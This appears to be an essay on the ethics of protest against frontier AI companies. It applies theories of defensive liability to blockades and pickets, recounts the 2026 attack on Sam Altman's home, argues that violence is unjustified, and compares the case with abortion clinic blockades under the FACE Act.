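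To apply this condition, activists have to tell causes from background conditions. Lim imagines a train that carries only people who work for heavily polluting companies, and supposes that all of them are liable. The journey helps them pollute, but so does breakfast, and he thinks neither is a proper target. He lists several philosophical tests for causes and doesn't choose between them, although the choice matters. On one test, an activity is a cause only if it is present when the injustice occurs and absent when it doesn't. Supper fails that test, because officials who separate nobody also eat it. On another, an activity is a cause if whether, when and how it happens influences whether, when and how the injustice happens. A good night's sleep might pass that test, since a rested official may finish his plans sooner. To rule out protest at the home, activists need something closer to the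 first test.

### Which rights a liable person keeps

Most philosophers say that the rights a wrongdoer forfeits only have to be roughly commensurate with the rights he violates. If he always forfeited the same right he violated, we would implausibly be allowed to torture torturers. Applied to frontier AI, that rule would also be alarming, because anyone who wrongfully threatened to kill people would lose his own right to life. Lim thinks the commensurability view is true but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why a torturer's right against torture isn't commensurate with the right he violates.

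Lim's own answer starts from the right each of us normally has to run our own life, which the official uses to separate families. He therefore forfeits his claim to carry on with that activity undisturbed, whichever rights of other people he violated. He could break up a thousand families and still keep the right to his own. In support, Lim points out that we can sometimes escape a threat by walking away. The person threatening us can't complain that this frustrates his plans, but it would be odd to say that he had lost his right not to be hurt when nobody needs to hurt him.

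On this view, a liable chief executive would keep his claims to privacy and family life, because they play no part in training a model, but would lose his claim to hold meetings about the next training run undisturbed. A liable engineer would lose her claim to work on the model without interruption, even at her kitchen table, but would keep her claim to undisturbed evenings off.

This argument does less to protect people from bodily harm. Lim accepts that in many real cases a person who is responsible for a wrongful threat has no complaint about being harmed. He observes that Martin Luther King and Nelson Mandela said their movements did not target people directly, and that activists usually defend this restraint by saying that attacks on people are counterproductive. He argues that this counts only against attacks that would backfire and doesn't rule out attacking people in principle. His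 condition about activities gives some protection, because a lockout can end with the working day, while a broken arm would interfere with everything else an engineer does. But a broken arm would also interfere with the rest of a mugger's life, and victims are sometimes permitted to break one. So most of the protection has to come from the limits on defensive force.

### A picket, a subpoena and a locked door

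A picket outside an executive's house usually disturbs his family life without disrupting the company's work. Even if he works from home, the picket also disturbs anyone who lives with him, which is why Lim specifies that the official in his example, who works from his living room, lives alone. Altman has a husband and a small child. Lim thinks relatives and neighbours may be liable if they knowingly give a wrongdoer emotional or material support, though he treats children as exempt. This seems too harsh on a spouse, since on Bazargan's account of complicity, cooking an executive's dinner does not give someone a role in his company.

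Lim accepts that a misdirected protest may still be permissible if the burdens are very small, or if the people caught up in it are willing to bear them. A single quiet hour-long protest with placards on the pavement might qualify if it did some good, but a noisy crowd every Sunday would not.

In November 2025, an investigator from the San Francisco public defender's office went on stage during a public talk and served Altman with the subpoena in the Stop AI case. Serving a subpoena doesn't depend on liability, because courts can require evidence from people who have done nothing wrong. Liability does matter when protesters interrupt a talk. If the speaker is recruiting engineers or raising money, they are interfering with something that speeds up the work. If he is talking about his childhood, the protest is more like interrupting an official's supper. In both cases, the audience loses part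 of its evening.

A protest at the office fits Lim's condition best, though not perfectly. Strictly, a chain only stops an engineer from walking through a door, and walking through a door doesn't train a model, just as the polluters' train journey doesn't cause pollution. But she can spend the morning however she likes except at her desk, so she loses almost entirely the work that the protesters object to. The chain also stops people who came for other reasons, such as to collect a coat, and they lose something the protesters don't object to.

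Activists may answer that they can't get near the decisions that matter, because executives make them behind closed doors. Lim acknowledges this worry. He replies that his account identifies the right targets given all the facts, and leaves open what activists should do when they lack those facts. He also accepts that an urgent injustice can sometimes justify burdening the wrong target. But the fact that an executive's house is easier to find than the room where he approves a training run doesn't connect the house more closely to that training run.

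### The attack

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set an outside gate on fire, and SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reports that security staff put the fire out. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the authorities allege that he travelled to the city to kill Altman, and that he threatened to burn down the headquarters less than an hour after the attack. They say his writings show that he opposed AI and feared it would cause human extinction.

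State prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, the second for a security guard at the house. The state charges carry penalties of 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors separately charged him over an unregistered firearm and the use of explosives against property, which carry maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years.

The accused pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, as Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reported. At that point officials had not said whether Altman was at home during the attack. The defence says that he was in a mental health crisis and did not want to hurt anyone. WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes his public defender, Diamond Ward, as calling the case a "property crime, at best". District Attorney Brooke Jenkins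 replied that the attack targeted Altman and that she had the evidence to support the charges.

In July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which can allow a defendant to receive treatment instead of going to trial. Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion for the time being, and that the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors will have to show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

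Groups that campaign about the dangers of AI condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, said the accused had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, although the group had flagged one as ambiguous. OpenAI said it welcomed a good-faith debate. Its spokesperson rejected violence against anyone, "regardless of the AI lab they work at" (Gold, 2026, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail*). Altman published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it would deter the next attacker. He also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified.

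The attack makes later protests at executives' homes more burdensome, even peaceful ones. A family that has had a firebomb thrown at its gate can't tell which of the strangers outside are harmless. Protesters who intend only to hold up signs should expect to frighten the people inside much more than they would have before April.

No verdict on the accused will settle whether an attack like this could ever be justified. Psychosis might excuse the attacker, but it has no bearing on whether Altman had lost his right not to be attacked.

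### Reasons that defeat liability

Being liable to lose a morning's work doesn't make anyone liable to be injured or killed. The size of the harm alone rules out violence against most of the staff, at least on Bazargan's Complex Account.

On McMahan's account, an executive who knowingly and without excuse endangered billions of people would still not be liable to be killed. Killing him would not be out of proportion to the wrong, but it would not avert the danger, because his successor would inherit the same staff and rivals, and probably the same plans.

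Violence attracts attention, which is also most of what a blockade achieves. But being liable to lose a morning so that the public will listen is very different from being liable to be killed for the same purpose. Violence also attracts a worse kind of attention. After the April attack, groups that wanted to talk about AI had to explain how they knew the suspect.

The third reason is that lawful means remain. Protesters can campaign, vote, lobby and go to court, and staff can resign and speak out, as Coxon did days before several chief executives called for a slowdown. Internalists about necessity conclude that the executive isn't liable to violence while these means might work. Externalists conclude only that attacking him would be wrong. Even on their view, he may have a complaint of his own, because the humanitarian right that Quong and Firth describe clearly covers death and injury.

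### Reasons that would remain even if he were liable

Uncertainty about the threat affects liability only on some accounts. On Ferzan's, liability depends on what the defender (here, the attacker) knows, so uncertainty protects the executive. On McMahan's, it depends on the facts. If the company was going to cause a catastrophe, the attacker's doubts don't make the executive any less liable, though they do make it unjustifiable to act on a guess.

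The threat also isn't immediate, which matters because people who fear a catastrophe some years away have time to try gentler methods and see what happens, unlike a victim with a gun to her head. Admittedly, with AI there may be no moment as obvious as the one when Frowe's parked car pulls out of the driveway. That is a good argument for acting early through law and inspection, but not for letting each frightened person decide when the moment has come.

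A private person can easily be wrong about who is liable, because he may misjudge the danger, the executive's reasons or the effects of an attack, and he has nobody to correct him. This risk of error doesn't restore any rights that an executive has really lost, so it affects only whether acting against her is permissible. It counts much more heavily against violence than against a blockade, because protesters who wrongly lock someone out can apologise and compensate her for the lost morning. Strong conviction is not much of a safeguard, since illness can make people entirely certain of something.

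The danger to other people also counts against the attack, whether or not the executive is liable. Jenkins, in Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026), called the attack "an extreme danger to those around him" as well as an attempt on his life. A fire at a house can kill children, guests and neighbours who have nothing to do with AI. The guard was protecting a household, which adds nothing to the danger that protesters fear. Attackers would have to satisfy wide proportionality for all these people, and that requires a large and likely benefit. The executive and his guard may also defend themselves. On Lim's account, a liable person may not fight off people who are rightfully interfering with his unjust activity, but an attack on his home and his life is not that kind of interference.

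### The argument for violence

The most serious argument for violence is that these limits are inconsistent with the protesters' own beliefs. If a defender may kill the man in Rodin's roulette case to save one stranger from a one-in-ten chance of death, it seems absurd that nobody may kill to save eight billion people from a catastrophe that some heads of AI companies think is at least as likely. On this argument, a protester who claims to accept their estimates but only sits in a doorway doesn't really believe them. Some critics of the protesters use the same reasoning to argue that talk of extinction invites murder.

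The argument shows at most that the probability is high enough. It leaves out the other reason the defender may shoot, which is that shooting stops the gun from going off. In a closer comparison, somebody else would pick up the gun as soon as the first man fell, and several people in the room would be trying to get everyone to put their guns down. Killing the first man would save nobody and would make the others less willing to disarm. So a protester can consistently believe that the danger is enormous and refuse to attack anyone.

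A defender of violence could reply that one attack would achieve nothing, but widespread fear might work if it drove enough people out of the industry. Lim notes that targeting officials may discourage others from planning unjust laws. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on any one person being irreplaceable. But it means harming some people to frighten others, and most of the people threatened would be engineers who are at most slightly to blame. It would also probably make the danger from AI worse. Frightened companies would share less with outsiders, the staff with the most doubts might leave first, and governments would treat warnings about extinction as a security problem. A slowdown requires rival companies to accept inspectors and trust their findings, and fear of attack would make both harder.

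Nobody knows exactly how large these effects would be, but a person who can't tell whether killing would raise or lower the risk can't claim a lesser-evil justification. Citing the eight billion lives at stake doesn't help him, because the killing may cause a vast number of expected deaths instead of preventing them.

### Flanigan on futile resistance

Some philosophers have defended political violence against states, and the most careful of them accept similar limits. Flanigan, in *From Self-Defense to Violent Protest*, examines the argument that people may defend themselves against wrongful force by the state just as they may against anyone else. He thinks it permits much less than its supporters think. Resistance would often be imprudent, because the state will respond with more force, and it would often fail, so it can't be necessary for averting the wrong. It can also be disproportionate,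 as when a driver could escape a wrongful arrest only by killing the officer.

Liability is the last of his limits. Flanigan imagines a woman on death row for a crime she didn't commit. Judges and prosecutors refuse to look at the evidence that would clear her, and she could escape only by killing a guard who knows nothing about it. The guard is not responsible enough to be liable to be killed, and she can't reach the people who are. Violence against an AI company has the same problem, since an attacker is likely to meet a guard at the gate long before anyone who approves training runs. The case for such violence is also weaker, because killing the prison guard would at least save the woman's life.

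Flanigan finds it perverse that a state can wrong people and also create the conditions that make it impermissible for them to resist. He therefore offers a different justification for violence, which doesn't require it to work. In his example, a schoolboy knows that kicking the bully who takes his lunch money will change nothing and may make things worse, yet kicking him seems permissible. Flanigan thinks violent protest can be a fitting way to reject a wrong when the wrongdoer has left the victim able only to give in or resist in vain. He argues only that such protest is permissible, not that people should engage in it.

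This could appeal to somebody who thinks AI companies are risking his life and have bought the politicians who might have stopped them. But the companies haven't closed off every remedy. Some of their chief executives are asking for binding laws, and protesters can still speak, organise and stand for office. Flanigan's argument also concerns people whom a state has trapped in this way, so it would need much more work to cover a company whose opponents are still free to campaign against it. Loren's kick leaves only a bruise, and justifying that is very different from justifying a killing, or a fire that might reach a child.

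Pasternak (2026), in *Three Readings of Violent Protests*, agrees that a disapproving look is too weak a response to a colleague who uses a racial slur, but she doubts that we can say how much violence it takes to express a given message, or why the message needs violence at all. She also rejects the idea that protesters may punish people because the courts have failed to, since that failure doesn't make an angry group any better at doing justice. She thinks violent protest against grave state injustice is sometimes defensible as a way of protecting people, but only when the injustice is real and pervasive. Protesters and engineers disagree about whether frontier AI is such an injustice, and protesters can forcefully reject the companies' conduct without hurting anybody, as Kaufmyn did by sitting in front of a chained door and going to jail for it.

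## Abortion clinic blockades and who decides that a worker is liable

An AI protester who says that engineers are liable to lose a morning's work relies on her own judgement that their work wrongfully endangers people. Opponents of abortion have made the same kind of claim about clinic staff for decades, and some have acted on it by blocking the doors. Many people who sympathise with one of these groups strongly object to the other, so the comparison helps show whether they accept the argument about liability or only like the cause.

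### The blockades and the law against them

Randall Terry founded Operation Rescue in the 1980s and told its supporters that if they believed abortion was murder, they should act as though it was. Supporters sat in front of clinic doors, often in large numbers, and waited for the police to carry them away. They called this a rescue because they believed a child might live each time a woman couldn't get in. In the summer of 1991, police in Wichita, Kansas, made more than 2,000 arrests during one such campaign.

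The blockades also kept out patients who had come for contraception, cancer screening or prenatal care. Just Security's *Separating Fact from Fiction in FACE Act Enforcement* points out that many were poor women with few other places to go. Some blockaders also injured staff. The National Abortion Federation, which represents clinics, counts at least 11 murders, 26 attempted murders, 42 bombings and 203 arsons by opponents of abortion since 1977. Most people who blocked doors had no part in these crimes, but a nurse arriving for work couldn't easily tell which of them might be violent.

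In 1994, the year after a gunman killed a doctor outside a Florida clinic, Congress passed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act. It forbids people to use force, threats or physical obstruction to interfere with reproductive health services or religious worship. It protects both abortion clinics and pregnancy centres that counsel against abortion, and it does not ban picketing or prayer. A first nonviolent blockade carries at most six months in prison.

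According to Just Security, the FACE Act deterred blockades very effectively until 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion and emboldened activists. But the three main prosecutions that followed were for earlier blockades, which OSV News' *Pro-life activist convicted under FACE Act receives DOJ settlement* places in Washington and Sterling Heights, Michigan, in 2020 and in Mount Juliet, Tennessee, in 2021. Lauren Handy, who led the Washington blockade, received the longest sentence, 57 months, because prosecutors had added a conspiracy charge that carries heavier penalties than the Act itself.

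In January 2025 President Trump pardoned Handy and 22 others, according to The Dialog's *Justice Department report alleges Biden administration bias in prosecutions of pro-life activists*, though Just Security counts 24 pardons. The Justice Department then said it would limit abortion-related cases to "extraordinary circumstances", such as death or serious injury, and dropped three civil suits. In April 2026 it published an 882-page report accusing the Biden administration of using the Act as a weapon against abortion opponents. Kristen Clarke, who had run the department's civil rights division, replied that it had enforced the law even-handedly. By the end of July, Paul Vaughn, one of the Mount Juliet blockaders, had won a seven-figure settlement over his prosecution and a dawn raid on his home.

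Meanwhile the department has used the Act against other protesters. It charged 39 people, some of them journalists, after demonstrators disrupted a January 2026 service at a church in St Paul, Minnesota, where a pastor is also the local field director of the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Lawyers in the case believe nobody had been prosecuted under the Act's section on worship before, according to FOX 9's *Journalists Don Lemon, Georgia Fort seek dismissal in St. Paul church protest*. In October a federal judge dismissed a civil suit over a protest at a New Jersey synagogue, but the government may file it again (Singh, 2026, *US judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit that used abortion clinic access law*).

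The Act is neutral between causes, but whom it protects in practice has depended heavily on who enforces it. Each side says a different administration applied it unfairly.

### The symmetry objection

If a protester's sincere belief that a worker takes part in a grave wrong were enough to make the worker liable, clinic blockaders and AI protesters could use the same argument to justify locking workers out.

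| Step in the argument | Clinic blockader | AI protester |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is in danger | Fetuses, whom he regards as children | Everyone alive |
| What the staff do | Perform abortions or help with them | Build systems that may escape control |
| Why lawful protest isn't enough | Decades of it have not ended abortion | The companies keep building and lawmakers are slow |
| What a blockade does | Turns away that day's patients | Delays a little work and attracts attention |

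On this principle, almost everyone would be liable to somebody. A nurse would lose her right to get to work whenever a stranger became convinced that she was a murderer, and regain it if he changed his mind. Someone who thought that advanced AI would save 40 million lives a year could chain the office doors shut at a group that lobbies for a pause.

Few defenders of AI protest would accept that principle, but a stronger version of the objection doesn't depend on it. Protesters can act only on what they believe to be true. If AI protesters may act on their own judgment about who is liable, they need to explain why clinic blockaders may not do the same.

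### Facts, evidence and agreement

The usual reply is that liability depends on the facts. On McMahan's account, the nurse is liable only if abortion actually wrongs the fetus, and the engineer only if her company actually threatens people wrongfully. One of these claims can be true and the other false, so it is consistent to think that only one of the workers is liable. This defeats the crude version of the objection. But it is of little use to someone deciding whether to chain a door, because he would block the same people whether his rule was to block those who are liable or those he is convinced are liable.

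The theories of liability also favour AI protesters less than one might expect. Suppose the blockaders and the AI protesters are each right about the wrong they fear, and the nurse and the engineer sincerely disagree with them. Under Ferzan's test, probably neither worker would be liable. On Quong's account the nurse is easier to hold liable, because she would be wrong about whether someone has a right, while an engineer who thinks her models are safe is wrong only about the danger. Even then, the blockaders would need more than a claim about the fetus's moral status. Judith Thomson argued in *A Defense of Abortion* (1971) that a right to life doesn't include a right to use another person's body. Opponents commonly answer that parents owe their own children more than they owe strangers.

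A better reply is that the dispute over AI is more open to evidence than the dispute over abortion. Abortion protesters and clinic workers mostly agree about what happens inside a clinic but disagree about the moral status of the fetus, which no experiment can settle. AI protesters and OpenAI's staff agree that killing everyone would be terrible and disagree mainly about how likely it is. Experts are divided on that too, but test results and incidents bear on the answer. AI protesters can therefore say what would change their minds, and an engineer who disagrees with them can recognise it as evidence.

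This difference is real, but part of it favours the clinic blockader. He knows what is about to happen and to whom. If he is right about the fetus, turning one woman away may save a life, and Lim's argument that stopping one killing is right even if others go on applies to him directly. An AI protester can't name anyone who would be saved by locking an office. And if evidence can answer the question about AI, protesters have a reason to demand inspections before they chain doors. The clinic blockader has less reason to wait for evidence, because it isn't clear what evidence would settle the question about the fetus.

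When AI protesters cite Rodin's roulette case to show that they needn't be certain, their argument becomes more like that of clinic blockaders. Someone who is undecided about abortion, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a fetus has an adult's right to life, can cite Rodin's case against a clinic. If he prevents one abortion, he can claim to have saved a tenth of a life in expectation. An AI protester can claim the same by reducing the chance of 8 billion deaths by one in 80 billion, an effect too small for anyone to measure. Some philosophers deny that we should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, but this doesn't fully separate the cases, because whether AI's benefits justify its risks is also partly a moral question.

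The sum also leaves out the pregnant woman, and here the cases differ most. The engineer loses a morning, but a patient who can't get in may miss a cancer test, or the last day on which she could legally have an abortion, and then have to carry a pregnancy she doesn't want. People disagree about whether anything could justify making her bear that, but whatever the status of the fetus, it is far more than three hours' work. Many opponents of abortion also regard the woman as a second victim, so on their own view she isn't liable and they need a lesser-evil justification for blocking her.

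This suggests that, whoever's cause is right, people with a serious and well-supported fear may impose only small burdens that they can make up for. That rule would exclude most clinic blockades but might allow a short one at an office. AI protesters who relied on it would also have to accept losing a morning if people who think a pause would cost millions of lives chained the protesters' door.

AI protesters can also point out that almost every moral view condemns human extinction, so they aren't asking anyone to accept a contested view about who counts as a person. But almost everyone thinks it wrong to kill innocent people, and that doesn't settle whether abortion clinics do. In both cases people agree about the principle and disagree about whether it applies. With AI, they disagree about whether the risk is large enough, whether the benefits justify it and whether a particular programmer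 is liable for it. AI protesters also can't dismiss the blockaders as merely enforcing a religious doctrine, since the group behind the Washington blockade included atheists.

Agreement about extinction gives AI protesters a better chance of persuading a majority, which also gives them less excuse for bypassing it.

### Imposing a verdict on the majority

Rawls thought civil disobedience may "warn and admonish" but must not be a threat. Ronald Dworkin objected to protest that tries to make a policy too burdensome for the majority that still favours it. Peter Singer distinguished breaking the law to publicise an issue from breaking it to coerce. All three worried that a determined minority would replace the majority's decision with its own.

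Later writers have relaxed this restriction. Daniel Markovits and William Smith allow some coercion to make a society reconsider a question, as long as protesters don't try to force the answer. Smith thinks people could only interpret recurring blockades as an attempt to make a decision more burdensome. That counts against Stop AI's months of blockades much more than against a blockade on a single Saturday.

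In *Domination and Disobedience*, Aitchison (2018) thinks the amount of disruption matters, because blocking a road for an hour is an inconvenience while blocking it for a week is coercion. He defends coercion, even in democracies, against domination that is intense, meaning that unaccountable power does serious harm, and entrenched, meaning that this power distorts the conditions in which argument could change anything. That description might fit AI companies that endanger everyone while lobbying against regulation, but it is harder to apply to an industry in which some chief executives have asked for binding laws.

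The democratic objection also assumes that a majority has decided something. Between 1973 and 2022 the Supreme Court prevented states from banning abortion outright, so clinic blockaders could say that voters had no way to change the law. Their critics could answer that constitutional rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. Since 2022 voters in several states have decided the question directly, and someone who blocks a clinic there is defying them. Legislatures have decided very little about frontier AI, so protesters who delayed a training run would mostly be overriding a company's decision, not the public's. But Stop AI wants a permanent ban, which no electorate has voted for. If the group imposed one by making the work impossible, the objection would apply in full.

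Badano and Nuti, in *Must the Subaltern Speak Publicly?*, object to winning in this way because officials who give in to disruption may act out of fear rather than because they now think the demand is just. But they exempt victims of severe injustice from the duty to rely on reasons alone. More privileged citizens may join the victims only if the victims authorise it. A fetus can't authorise anybody, so clinic blockaders can't meet that condition. AI protesters think they are in danger themselves, which gives them a better claim to speak as victims, if exposing people to that danger is a severe injustice.

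### Protest as reproof

Krahn (2025), in *Democracy, Disobedience, and Accountability*, accepts that a minority shouldn't force its views on everyone else but denies that burdensome protest always does so. He uses "reproof" for a response to bad conduct that lies between persuading people and penalising them. Suppose a volunteer at a park clean-up drops a chocolate wrapper and a neighbour cries "Don't do that!" She offers no argument, and her shock is unpleasant for him, but she wants him to see that he shouldn't litter rather than to make littering so unpleasant that he stops. She has failed if he drops the wrapper anyway once she turns round.

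Protesters can use a lockout in the same way, to show an engineer how seriously they take what she is doing while letting her decide whether to stop. Krahn thinks reproof may turn into force when the burden leaves someone no realistic choice. Losing a morning falls far short of that, but a patient whom blockaders turn away on the last legal day has no choice left. People who call a blockade a rescue also mean to prevent that day's abortions whether or not anyone inside changes her mind. Stop AI faces the same problem to the extent that it claims to be stopping an imminent threat. A protest that the group stages mainly for media coverage isn't really addressed to the engineer.

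Krahn's account makes culpability relevant again, though he doesn't say that it must. He notes that blame is unfitting when it falls on the wrong person, goes too far or responds to no wrongdoing, and he suggests that similar norms govern protest. Strictly, these norms require only wrongdoing, not blameworthiness. But the volunteer at the clean-up already accepts the reason he is ignoring, while an engineer who has studied the danger carefully and thinks it tiny isn't ignoring anything. Protesters can explain why they think she is wrong, but if they condemn her they treat an honest disagreement as indifference. Reproof is much more fitting for an executive who publishes a 25 percent estimate of the danger and keeps building, unless his defence succeeds. It is as unfitting for a nurse who has thought hard about abortion as it is for the engineer.

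Protesters might reply that they are reproving the company, and that the engineer is only an intermediary. Krahn allows for this with the example of prisoners neglected by a warden they never see. They can reach him only by throwing food at his officers, who are humane but bound by his orders, and Krahn thinks this might well be justified. But AI protesters can reach executives in other ways: through the press, at public talks and, in Altman's case, with a subpoena. If they burden staff to reach executives, they need some other justification, such as Lai and Lim's argument about sharing burdens fairly.

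None of this answers the symmetry objection, because clinic blockaders can say they are reproving people too. Krahn tries to answer only the democratic objection, and leaves open which protests are justified. On his account, a reproof is unfitting if there was nothing to protest about, and the two sides disagree about that.

### If the protesters are mistaken

Protesters who use McMahan's account against a sincere engineer have to accept that it applies to them too. If they turn out to be the mistaken ones, and somebody must lose out, it should be them.

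Protesters can answer that doing nothing is also a risk. But they could picket instead, so they have to justify the extra risk of wronging people that comes with a blockade. They can do that only by showing that a blockade achieves more than a picket would.

Like Bazargan's injured walker, protesters owe some people compensation even if they acted rightly. In the invented blockade, they owe it to the 100 people who weren't liable. If each lost three hours' pay at $25 an hour, the protesters would owe them $7,500, which a campaign group could raise beforehand. The other 700 lost 2,100 hours, worth $210,000 at $100 an hour, but the company would bear most of that loss because it pays their salaries anyway. The protesters would owe this larger sum only if they were mistaken about liability, and nobody may ever find out whether they were.

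Protesters do sometimes pay. The Los Angeles Times' *Charges to be dropped against 5 pro-Palestinian protesters at Stanford after mistrial* (2026) reports on five people who barricaded themselves inside the university president's offices in June 2024. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if each did 100 hours of community service and together they paid about $52,000. The money went to the university, not to any staff whose day they disrupted. The FACE Act lets victims sue blockaders directly, as Ms. Magazine's *Trump’s DOJ Claims Biden Administration Was Wrong to Prosecute Clinic Violence* (2026) notes, which is closer to what a person who has lost wages needs. But money can't undo a patient's missed deadline, so a promise to compensate excuses much less at a clinic than at an office.

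Tress's *US court dismisses federal case against New Jersey synagogue protesters* reports the judge's view that members of a group that blocks an entrance are liable only for their own conduct. Protesters will welcome that rule, but it conflicts with their claim that engineers are responsible for what thousands of people do together. The judge was interpreting a statute, and moral responsibility may extend further. If it does, a protester who only held a banner also shares responsibility when someone else chains the door to keep the cleaner out.

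Accepting arrest answers less of the objection than protesters hope. Theorists of civil disobedience value it as a sign of respect for the law, and it discourages people who aren't serious. But thousands of clinic blockaders accepted arrest, and some went to prison for far longer than Kaufmyn's week, so accepting arrest can't show which protesters are right. It also doesn't compensate the cleaner. And it means less when protesters can expect a pardon. However, Jonathan Darnel, a pardoned blockader, said in WBHM's *Trump DOJ’s limits on FACE Act enforcement fuel concern from abortion providers* that most abortion opponents were still afraid because states could punish them.

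Arrest at least passes the decision to somebody other than the protesters, though that person may share their convictions. A Kansas trial judge acquitted a woman who had trespassed at a Wichita clinic, accepting her necessity defence because he had concluded that life begins at conception. In *City of Wichita v. Tilson* (1993) the state's Supreme Court rejected his reasoning, warning that chaos would result if people's moral beliefs could excuse crimes against others who were acting legally. AI protesters who hope for a jury that shares their fears should consider whether they would have wanted that judge's ruling to stand.
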